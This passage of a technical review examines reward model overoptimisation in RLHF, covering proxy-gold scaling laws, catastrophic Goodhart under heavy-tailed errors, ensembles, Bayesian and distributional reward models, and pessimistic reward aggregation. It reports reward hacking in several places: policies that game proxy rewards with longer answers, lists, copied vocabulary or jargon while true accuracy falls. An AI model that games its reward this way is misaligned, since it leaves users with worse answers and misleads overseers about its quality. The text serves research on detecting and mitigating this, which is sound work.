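The constants a and b depend on the reward model. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

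Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The researchers set the KL penalty to zero for most of the reinforcement learning runs. When they added a penalty, the gold score at any given KL divergence was no higher than without it. Training only settled at an earlier point on the same curve, as if it had been stopped early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

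The set-up measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, so it also leaves out any gap between real labels and what people want.

### What later work has changed

Dropping the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO. The paper used GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward.

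The rise and fall is not inevitable. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that under best-of-n and some similar methods, the average true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. An engineer with some trustworthy ratings can therefore search for a single peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case in which optimisation does no harm because the proxy overrates every answer by the same amount and so still ranks them correctly.

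Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from an idealised model in which true rewards are normally distributed:

gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit and risks overoptimisation. More data raises the limit only slowly. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises it by about 10%.

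Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score followed √(log M) closely (R² = 0.992), while a straight line in M fitted badly (0.571). The exact form is still uncertain, because log M without the square root fitted almost as well (0.990). The experiment used best-of-n and reweighted sampled answers, so it didn't test policy training or human preferences.

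### When a KL penalty limits the damage

Whether a KL penalty protects the true reward depends on how likely the reward model is to make extreme errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. The penalty can fail if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

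They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an average proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To see why, take all the answers with a proxy reward above a large threshold t, and raise their total probability to c/t. They now contribute at least c to the average reward, since c/t × t = c. The KL cost is roughly

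(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(reward > t)]

where P is the probability under the reference policy. The factor c/t shrinks as t grows. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the total cost falls to zero. With a normal distribution, the logarithm grows like t² and the cost rises. The table shows the cost of adding at least 10 to the average reward (c = 10).

| Threshold t | Share of answers above t in the new policy | KL cost if P = 1/t³ | KL cost if rewards are normal |
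|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | about 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | about 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | about 500,000 |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy behaves normally 99.99% of the time. If true utility is light-tailed, average utility has hardly changed, so the huge proxy reward comes almost entirely from error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Their theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them.

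The penalty can work when errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. If true utility also has no upper limit, the best policy's utility grows without limit as the penalty is relaxed. The errors must be independent as well as light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is unbiased at every level of utility and has no heavy tails. True utility has a standard deviation of 1. The proxy has errors only where utility is between −1 and 1, and those errors have a standard deviation of 2. To reach a proxy score of 10 through utility alone, an answer would have to be ten standard deviations above average. An answer with a utility of 1 needs an error of 9, which is only 4.5 standard deviations. Nearly all of the highest scores therefore belong to answers with a utility of 1 or less.

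Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for token sequences with extreme rewards under one of them, Starling 7B. The best sequence they found scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for ordinary answers, but it was extremely improbable. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

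If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails don't explain why Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that errors depend on utility, so answers with large errors also tend to be bad. They can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open models.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the theory by making a proxy's scores heavy-tailed. They raised the scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs, which preserves the ranking of answers but greatly exaggerates the extremes. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point.

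Replacing KL with a Rényi divergence of higher order, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily, made training more stable. In the table's heavy-tailed example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from about 11.5 at t = 1,000 to 16 at t = 100,000, while the KL divergence falls. An engineer could also cap the reward, which removes the tail. But as Kwa and colleagues point out, a cap distorts the objective when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

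### Errors that averaging can't remove

Averaging several estimates of each option reduces random error but not error that the estimates share. The table uses the earlier example of 100 projects, whose true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. In the last column, half of the error variance comes from error shared by all the estimates of a project.

| Estimates averaged for each project | Winner looks worth / is worth, independent errors | Winner looks worth / is worth, half shared |
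|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 / 1.8 | 3.5 / 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.8 / 2.2 | 3.2 / 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 2.5 / 2.5 | 3.1 / 2.0 |

With independent errors, enough estimates remove the curse. With shared errors, the winner remains overrated by about 1 however many estimates the analyst collects.

Training makes some shared errors worse than this table suggests. A reward model's preference for length, for example, applies to nearly every prompt, so the policy can learn to exploit it by writing more. A random error on one answer gives the policy little it can use on other prompts.

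*Better Call Reward* (2026) found this kind of drift in a model trained on legal questions. After training, the model's accuracy on 320 test questions was 43 percentage points lower, and its answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. Between steps 15 and 45 of the 476 training steps, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on a smaller test set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence from the starting policy was still below 0.01, so a small divergence did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

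The same thing can happen when an engineer optimises a prompt without changing the model's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a prompt change that raised a model's score from 23% to 80% on a measure of how well its explanations matched reference explanations. The model had copied the references' vocabulary and was no more precise at identifying defects.

Correcting for one known bias may not be enough. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, correcting for length in the training objective didn't reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Combining several reward models has a similar limit, because the models can fail in the same way, as Hahami and colleagues note.

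More labels from the same annotators wouldn't reveal a bias they share, such as mistaking length for thoroughness. Detecting it takes a different kind of evidence, such as whether an answer's claims match their sources or whether people who followed its advice got what they wanted.

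## Representing doubt about a learned reward

An ordinary reward model outputs only a score, so an engineer can't tell from the output how unreliable the score is or how much to discount it. Some methods train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. Others put a probability distribution over one model's weights, or train a model to predict a range of scores for each answer. The resulting spread around the score can reflect limited training data, noise in individual judgements, or lasting disagreement between the people judging. An engineer who confuses these may pay for more labels on a question that people will never agree about, or trust a score for a kind of answer absent from the training data.

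### What an ordinary reward model leaves out

Engineers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with a head, a final layer that outputs one number. The network turns a prompt and an answer into a list of features, φ, and the head adds them up with weights θ, so that r = θᵀφ. Training looks for the weights that make the annotators' choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model:

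maximise Σᵢ log s(θᵀdᵢ), where s(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here dᵢ is the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. Liu and colleagues point out that if the features are fixed, this is logistic regression on feature differences.

The fitted score doesn't show how much evidence supports it. If seven of ten annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is log(7/3), or about 0.85. The model outputs the same gap if 700 of 1,000 annotators prefer A, although the standard error falls from about 0.69 to 0.07. A prediction of 50% may mean that people are evenly split or that the model has learned nothing about such answers. The level of a score doesn't show the amount of evidence either, because comparisons determine scores only up to an additive constant for each prompt.

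Most preference datasets also lose information by recording only which answer won. Hahami and colleagues note that preferences of 51% and 99% then get the same label. If the dataset recorded the share of people who preferred an answer, the log loss would be lowest when the two answers' scores differed by 0.04 for 51% and by 4.6 for 99%.

If a label records only that A won, the training loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' rewards grows, however close the comparison was. Similar comparisons can correct this if each label comes from one annotator, because an answer preferred 51% of the time then loses almost as often as it wins. Majority voting removes that correction. Hahami and colleagues suggest using AI judges that state their confidence. This would show how close a comparison was, but not how uncertain the reward model is about that kind of answer.

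### Ensembles and what their members share

An ensemble of K reward models gives each answer K scores. Engineers usually take the mean as the estimate and the standard deviation as the uncertainty:

r̄ = (1/K) Σₖ rₖ and u = √[ Σₖ (rₖ − r̄)² / (K − 1) ]

Ensemble members have to differ, or they would all give the same score. Engineers can change the random seed used in fine-tuning or give each member a different resample of the comparisons. To save computation, they can also have the members share one frozen network and train only the heads. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods from ETH Zurich, does this with 20 small heads, which takes little more computation than running one model. It also tests eight sets of low-rank adapters (LoRA), small trainable additions to the network's weights. These let the features vary, but each set needs its own pass through the network. Five separate models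 need five times as much computation as one.

An ensemble can overstate doubt because comparisons don't determine the overall level of each member's scores. Suppose one member scores two answers 3 and 2, while another scores them −3 and −4. They agree completely about the comparison, but the standard deviation for each answer is 4.2. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls the sum towards zero. An engineer can also measure the spread of the gap between the two scores, since any constant a member adds to both cancels.

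Small ensembles give poor estimates of the spread in their members' scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the variance estimated from K members has a relative standard error of √(2/(K − 1)). Hahami and colleagues give this as 71% for five members, and it is 32% for 20.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested which differences between ensemble members matter. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each size and task. On ordinary test comparisons, the 25 models were nearly equal in accuracy. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

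The models diverged when they chose the best of many candidates. Given 16 summaries, two models with the same pretraining seed chose the same one 57% of the time, compared with 40% for two models with different pretraining seeds. When a model chose from 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.88 on average. Models with the same pretraining seed scored that summary 2.63, and models with different ones scored it 2.35. Varying only the fine-tuning therefore revealed less than half as much overrating as varying the pretraining did.

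The next table shows how often the chosen answer beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger reward model. Each ensemble has five members and uses their average score.

| Reward model that chose the answer | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

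The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the test with PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on that data. PaLM 2 also favoured the ensembles over single models, but on assistant replies it showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble.

Even ensemble members with different pretraining shared some errors, and reinforcement learning exploited them. Lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected assistant replies in the preference data, but roughly half of the policy's replies after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original post. When the reward was for factual consistency, the policy learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the chances of error. The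 members agreed in each case, so averaging their scores, taking the lowest or penalising disagreement would not have helped.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles extrapolate. Members tend to disagree about close comparisons, but far from the training data they can all extend the same pattern in the same direction. Adding members doesn't solve the problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the trained policy converges to the best policy for the biased average reward.

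### A Gaussian posterior over the last layer

A Bayesian reward model can represent uncertainty with a single network. The simplest version keeps the features fixed and asks which weights θ are plausible given the comparisons. It starts from a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ for each weight. Up to a constant, the log of the posterior is then

L(θ) = Σᵢ log s(θᵀdᵢ) − (λ/2)‖θ‖²

This function has a single peak, θ̂, which ordinary training with a penalty on large weights would find. The second derivative of log s(z) is −s(z)(1 − s(z)), so the curvature at the peak, with its sign reversed, is

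H = λI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ

where pᵢ is the probability that the fitted model gives to the annotator's choice. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and curvature. Its covariance matrix is H⁻¹, written Σ without a subscript. Since the score is a weighted sum of the features, it is also normally distributed:

r ~ Normal(θ̂ᵀφ, φᵀΣφ)

The variance of the reward gap between two answers is dᵀΣd, where the difference d between their features replaces φ. The gap is safer to use than a single answer's reward, because comparisons provide no information about a feature that every answer shares.

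Suppose the two features are clear working and lists, and λ = 1. In 100 comparisons, the answers differ by one unit in clear working and not at all in lists, and annotators prefer the clearer answer 70% of the time. The entry in H for clear working is then about 1 + 100 × 0.21 = 22, while the entry for lists stays at 1. If two new answers differ only by one unit in clear working, the reward gap between them has a standard deviation of 1/√22, or about 0.21. If they differ only in lists, the standard deviation is 1 for a difference of one unit and 3 for a difference of three. The uncertainty therefore grows, as it should, when answers differ more in ways that annotators never compared.

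The posterior also gives the chance that the ranking is wrong, which is Φ(−gap / standard deviation), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives a similar formula for the chance that an advantage has the wrong sign, in which case training would reinforce an answer it should discourage. The paper also notes that replacing each advantage with its posterior mean gives the ordinary update, so the method has to use the posterior's spread to affect training.

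This approach needs little memory and computation. A 7-billion-parameter model such as Mistral 7B has 4,096 features, so Σ has about 17 million entries. Scoring an answer takes one pass through the network and one multiplication by that matrix. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) adds the posterior to an already trained reward model, whose head has only about 512 parameters.

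*RewardUQ* simplifies H by dropping the factors pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so that it can update the matrix with little computation as new comparisons arrive. These factors are never above 0.25, so dropping them at least halves the standard deviation in directions with plenty of data. An engineer who drops them should use held-out comparisons to reset the width of the intervals.

### When the features are wrong

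The last-layer posterior covers doubt about how to weigh the features, but not about whether the features are adequate. If the network gives a valid proof and a subtly flawed one the same features, then d = 0. The gap then has zero mean and zero variance, so the model assigns probability 1 to the two proofs being equally good.

A single feature can also combine properties that should be separate. If a feature responds to both length and thoroughness, and annotators prefer thorough answers, each new comparison raises the posterior probability that a high value is good. A policy can then raise its score by padding its answers, and the posterior will show little uncertainty about their reward.

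In *RewardUQ*, methods that used features from a frozen network did much better when that network was already a reward model, tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. When it was a general-purpose language model, they did worse than methods that trained the network itself. The Bayesian head had the best combined score for accuracy and confidence in most settings, but an ensemble of small heads scored higher when the training data came from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset.

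Extending the Gaussian posterior to low-rank adapters throughout the network partly remedies this, because the features can then vary too. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) does this and reports less overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling than with a single model or an ensemble. The posterior still describes only weights close to one trained solution, so it doesn't include the features that another pretraining run would have produced. Varying the pretraining run made the largest difference in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment.

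The Bayesian non-negative reward model tries to improve the features. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, calculate the reward as

r = Σₖ aₖwₖ

where aₖ is how strongly an answer activates factor k, and wₖ is that factor's weight for all answers. Both must be non-negative, and their priors favour values near zero, so most factors drop out. Instead of fixed values, the network outputs a probability distribution for each activation, and training also learns a distribution for each weight. Duan and colleagues use the spread in the activations for noise in preferences and the spread in the weights for the model's ignorance. The extra computation is negligible next to the network's own.

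With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 40,000 comparisons, this raised accuracy on similar comparisons from 69% to 74%, while an ensemble reached 70%. Accuracy on HHH-Alignment, a separate test set, rose from 70% to 84%. On a set of comparisons built so that the worse answer was longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

These results are good for the scores, but they don't establish that the spreads are right. InfoRM, which filters out irrelevant features in another way, also reached 84% on HHH-Alignment, so the gain may come mainly from discarding misleading features. Under Bayes' rule, the pull towards the prior on each answer's activations would also have a weight of 1 in the training objective. Duan and colleagues use 0.00001, so the fitted spreads may differ greatly from a true posterior. Their main experiments measure accuracy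 and the quality of trained policies, not the calibration of the uncertainty.

### Spread that reveals disagreement

A mean-and-variance head outputs two numbers for each answer, an average score μ and a standard deviation σ. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, train such a head on ordinary comparisons. The predicted chance that answer a beats answer b is

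P(a beats b) = Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²) )

and the training loss is the negative log of the probability given to the annotator's choice. The cost is one extra output.

Comparing an answer with a range of others can show whether it is divisive or merely average, which a single comparison can't. For example, an answer with μ = 0 might face three opponents with μ = −3, 0 and 3, each with σ = 1. If the answer also has σ = 1, it wins 98%, 50% and 2% of the time. If it has σ = 10, because some people love it and others hate it, it wins 62%, 50% and 38%. A win rate that barely changes with the opponent therefore suggests a large spread.

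Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the spread to hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, what instructions they had, or a passing mistake. In one of their examples, a chatbot for college applicants can mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% of users who need it and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of users prefer the answer without it, so a Bradley–Terry model scores the answer with it 1.4 points lower.

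When comparisons are spread evenly over all the alternatives, Bradley–Terry scores provably rank each answer by its average chance of beating the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. There is also a proof that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly.

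To measure hidden context across a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain:

r² = Var[μ] / (Var[μ] + E[σ²])

They trained models on two sets of comparisons from Anthropic, one that annotators had judged for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. For the mean-and-variance head, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data. On the combined data, with no indication of which criterion applied to each comparison, it fell to 0.53.

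A variant that spreads probability over a fixed list of scores gave lower values throughout (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41) but showed the same drop. Values can therefore be compared across datasets only when they come from the same kind of head. The size of σ also has no meaning by itself, because doubling every μ and σ leaves the predictions unchanged.

The spread helped identify answers that were helpful but harmful. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply, the variant with a list of scores ranked the harmful reply higher 32% of the time when replies were compared by average score. Comparing them by the lowest 1% of each distribution reduced this to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. An ordinary model trained on the same data ranked the harmful reply higher 25% of the time.

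This approach treats the two scores in a comparison as independent draws, even though the same person judges both answers. If two answers are equally blunt, a reader who dislikes bluntness will mark both down, so bluntness won't affect which one they prefer. The formula would still count the disagreement between readers about bluntness twice, once for each answer.

### Predicting quantiles

A normal distribution has one peak, which is a poor description of an answer that people either love or hate. Quantile regression makes no assumption about the shape. To predict the level that a share τ of scores fall below, it uses a lopsided loss for a prediction q and an actual score y:

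τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

Raising q slightly reduces the loss at rate τ for every score above q and increases it at rate 1 − τ for every score below. The two effects cancel when a share τ of the scores lies below q. For the 5% quantile, overestimating a score by one point adds 19 times as much loss as underestimating it by one point.

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) trains 361 linear predictors on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one for each of 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and safety. Training them takes little compute but requires absolute ratings, which many preference datasets lack. A small network then weights the attributes based on the prompt. Used as an ordinary reward model, the system scored 91.2 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with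 90.8 for a similar system that predicts single values.

Dorka describes the result as a mixture of the attributes' distributions, but the formula averages their quantiles, which gives a different distribution. Suppose every rater gives an answer 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and the two attributes have equal weight. A mixture would have half its probability at 0.9 and half at 0.1. Averaging the quantiles gives 0.5 at every level, so the result has no spread and doesn't show that the attributes conflict.

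When a dataset has only one rating per answer, the spread comes from answers that the network represents similarly but that received different ratings. Some of that spread may reflect disagreement between raters, and some may reflect real differences in quality that the features don't capture.

### Variable returns are not ignorance

Distributional reinforcement learning also predicts distributions, but of something else. In reinforcement learning, the return is the total reward an agent collects from some point on, with later rewards counting for less. Standard methods learn the average return of each action. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos proposed learning the whole distribution in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), and both Dorka and Hahami and colleagues connect their own work to it. The return Z of action a in situation x has the same distribution as

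R + γZ′

where R is the next reward, Z′ is the return from the following situation and action, and γ is the discount on later rewards.

This distribution describes the variation an agent would expect even if it knew the environment perfectly. Consider a fair slot machine that pays 0 or 10. After a million plays, the agent's estimated return distribution should still have a standard deviation of 5, although the agent has nothing left to learn. For a machine the agent has never played, the same network may output a narrow distribution around any value, because training hasn't corrected that output.

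Before a language model writes an answer, the return varies because the policy may write different answers. Once the answer is complete, only doubt about the score itself remains, so a distribution over returns can't replace a posterior over the reward.

An engineer can represent both by training several models that each predict a distribution. The total variance then splits exactly:

total variance = variance of the members' means + average of the members' variances

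If three members of an ensemble predict means of 1, 2 and 3, each with a variance of 4, the total variance is 4.67. Of this, 0.67 comes from disagreement between the members and 4 from the variation they all predict. Only the 0.67 measures ignorance, and it misses any errors the members share.

### Testing what the spread measures

| Representation | What its spread represents | With unlimited data of the same kind | What it can miss |
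|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Ignorance | Shrinks on familiar answers | Errors that all members share |
| Last-layer posterior | Ignorance about how to weigh the features | Shrinks in the directions compared | Faulty or missing features |
| Non-negative model | Noise (activations) and ignorance (weights) | Only the ignorance should shrink | Spreads not shown to be calibrated |
| Mean-and-variance head | Disagreement and noise | Remains | Unfamiliar answers |
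| Quantile heads | Disagreement, noise and poor features | Remains | Conflict between attributes; unfamiliar answers |
| Distributional reinforcement learning | Variable outcomes | Remains | Ignorance of the reward or the environment |

A basic test compares the predicted preference probabilities with held-out choices, as with any other forecast. *RewardUQ* includes every comparison in both orders because "the first answer wins" would always be true in a dataset that always listed the preferred answer first.

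To test the uncertainty itself, *RewardUQ* gives each score an interval. If one answer scores 2.0 ± 0.5 and the other 1.0 ± 0.3, the gap is between 0.2 and 1.8, so the probability that the first is preferred should be between 55% and 86%. The test groups comparisons with similar bounds and counts an error when the first answer is preferred more or less often than those bounds allow. Bounds of 0% and 100% would always pass but are uninformative, so the paper also measures how often the two answers' intervals don't overlap, separately for right and wrong predictions. In its detailed examples, with models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, every method had an expected calibration error below 0.1 and an error for the bounds below 0.01.

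Another test can show whether a spread measures ignorance. An engineer leaves one kind of answer, such as lists, out of the training data and checks whether the spread is wider for that kind. Adding labelled examples of it should then narrow the spread. If the spread stays wide, it probably reflects noise or disagreement. The engineer can distinguish these by asking the same annotators to repeat their comparisons. Annotators who contradict their own earlier answers add noise, while those who repeat answers that conflict with each other's disagree.

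Detecting errors that every model shares requires harder test sets. Duan and colleagues studied length using comparisons from the RM-Bench benchmark in which the wrong answer is longer and better formatted. On these, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model picked the better answer only 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A method that represents ignorance well should have wide intervals on such a set. If its intervals are narrow, it has the same bias as the model it was meant to check.

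Ordinary held-out data also can't show how the uncertainty will behave once a policy starts optimising the score. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, different reward models' scores for the policy's answers diverged as training went on, so a spread measured beforehand would have been too small. Yet lists and long summaries still scored highly across the models. Finding that kind of shared error requires new human judgements of the trained policy's answers.

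## Using doubt about the reward during training

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each answer, so an engineer who has ten scores from an ensemble, or a probability distribution over scores, must first reduce them to a single number. Taking the mean discards the spread, and the resulting policy behaves as if there were no doubt. Most alternatives are forms of pessimism, which means scoring an answer below its average estimate when that estimate is uncertain.

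### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for an ensemble that gives an answer the scores r₁ to r_K:

mean: r̄

worst case: minᵢ rᵢ

uncertainty-weighted: r̄ − λ · variance

The engineer chooses λ, which sets how much disagreement among the reward models lowers an answer's value. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −2. The mean is 1.2, the worst case is −2, and the variance is 2.56, so at λ = 0.5 the uncertainty-weighted value is 1.2 − 0.5 × 2.56 = −0.08. If all ten models score another answer 1.0, its value is 1.0 under every rule, so the first answer wins only under the mean. All three rules assume that the models' scores share a common zero, which training on comparisons doesn't guarantee.

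### An adversary who pays to distort beliefs

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. Let p be the engineer's distribution over an answer's reward. An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to make the answer look as bad as possible, but pays β for each unit of KL divergence between Q and p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

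r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

To solve this, let Q⋆(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[exp(−r/β)] makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting Q⋆ gives

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = −β log C + β · KL(Q ‖ Q⋆)

The last term is never negative and is zero when Q equals Q⋆, so

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

For the disputed answer at β = 1, the adversary does best by raising the weight on the two low scores from 20% to 93%. This lowers the average to −1.73, and adding the adversary's penalty of 1.27 gives a value of −0.46. Suppose the reference policy writes the disputed answer and its rival equally often, and the KL penalty on the policy also has a weight of 1. Training on the mean would make the disputed answer 1.2 times as common as its rival, while training on the pessimistic reward would make the rival 4.3 times as common as the disputed answer.

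When β is large, distortion is expensive, so Q stays close to p and the value approaches the mean. As β shrinks towards zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the worst-case rule. In between, the formula expands to

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

where μ is the mean, σ² is the variance and κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. For a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero. The uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β) is then exact, but for other distributions it can be far off. The table shows this for the disputed answer.

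| β | Exact pessimistic reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.60 |

The variance formula penalizes too little at β = 1, and at β = 0.25 it gives a value below every member's score. Under the exact rule, the rival has the higher value whenever β is below about 7.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula as the default for ensembles of three to ten members. The distribution's shape is hard to estimate from so few scores, and when β is small, a single low score can dominate the result of the exact formula. An engineer using the variance formula could set the lowest score as a floor on its result. For heavy-tailed distributions, they suggest averaging over the worst few per cent of outcomes instead.

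Hahami and colleagues also set the adversary's β equal to the weight of the policy's KL penalty, so that λ no longer needs tuning, although they note that the two play different roles and need not match. In practice, this choice can make the ensemble's value very conservative. With K members, the exact value is never more than β log K above the lowest score, so at the KL weight of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, a ten-member ensemble's value would be within 0.023 of the minimum. Under the variance formula, λ would be 50, while Coste and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.5. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a hand-picked λ may compensate for poorly calibrated spreads in the ensemble's scores. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show which setting works best.

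### Why a similar derivation rewards uncertainty

Reversing the signs gives β log E_p[exp(r/β)], the optimistic formula that adds a bonus for uncertainty. At β = 1, it assigns the disputed answer a value of 1.78, above its mean of 1.2.

This version comes from "control as inference", which treats choosing an action as probabilistic inference. Each answer succeeds with probability exp(r/β), with rewards shifted so that the highest possible reward is zero. When the reward is uncertain, the chance of success is the average over possible rewards, E_p[exp(r/β)]. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each answer given success, and the trained policy matches those probabilities.

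Conditioning on success favours gambles, even when they are bad choices. For example, a list of people who doubled their money in a year will include many gamblers.

The optimistic formula assumes that p is correct and gives the answers that most likely produced a success, while the pessimistic formula assumes that p may be wrong in whatever direction does the most harm. Uncertainty alone is not a reason to use either, since an agent that trusts p and wants the highest expected reward should use the mean.

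The case for pessimism in RLHF rests on the optimiser's curse, which is that a search for high scores tends to find answers whose scores are too high. The adversary used in pessimistic training is a crude model of that search, and an engineer who could apply the exact Bayesian correction wouldn't need the adversary.

### The first tests on language models

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in the set-up Gao and colleagues introduced, where a large "gold" reward model stands in for people. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold model 7 billion. Each ensemble had five smaller reward models, fine-tuned on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

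With best-of-n sampling and reward models of 44 million parameters, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average for single models, and about 75% higher with flipped labels. These percentages depend on where the gold scale's zero is set, so the shape of the curves is better evidence. With flipped labels, the gold score rose and then fell under the mean rule, but it didn't fall under the other two rules, even when the system chose from 12,500 answers.

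Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

The ensemble's disagreement helps explain the difference. With flipped labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training under the mean rule, but only by about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. The policy trained on the mean was apparently exploiting individual members that overrated its answers. Four or five members were enough, and most reasonable values of λ worked well.

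### Penalising unfamiliar answers

An ensemble needs several reward models. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use one and penalise answers that differ from the starting policy's. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short, noisy code s and calculates the reward from the code alone. For each comparison, training maximises

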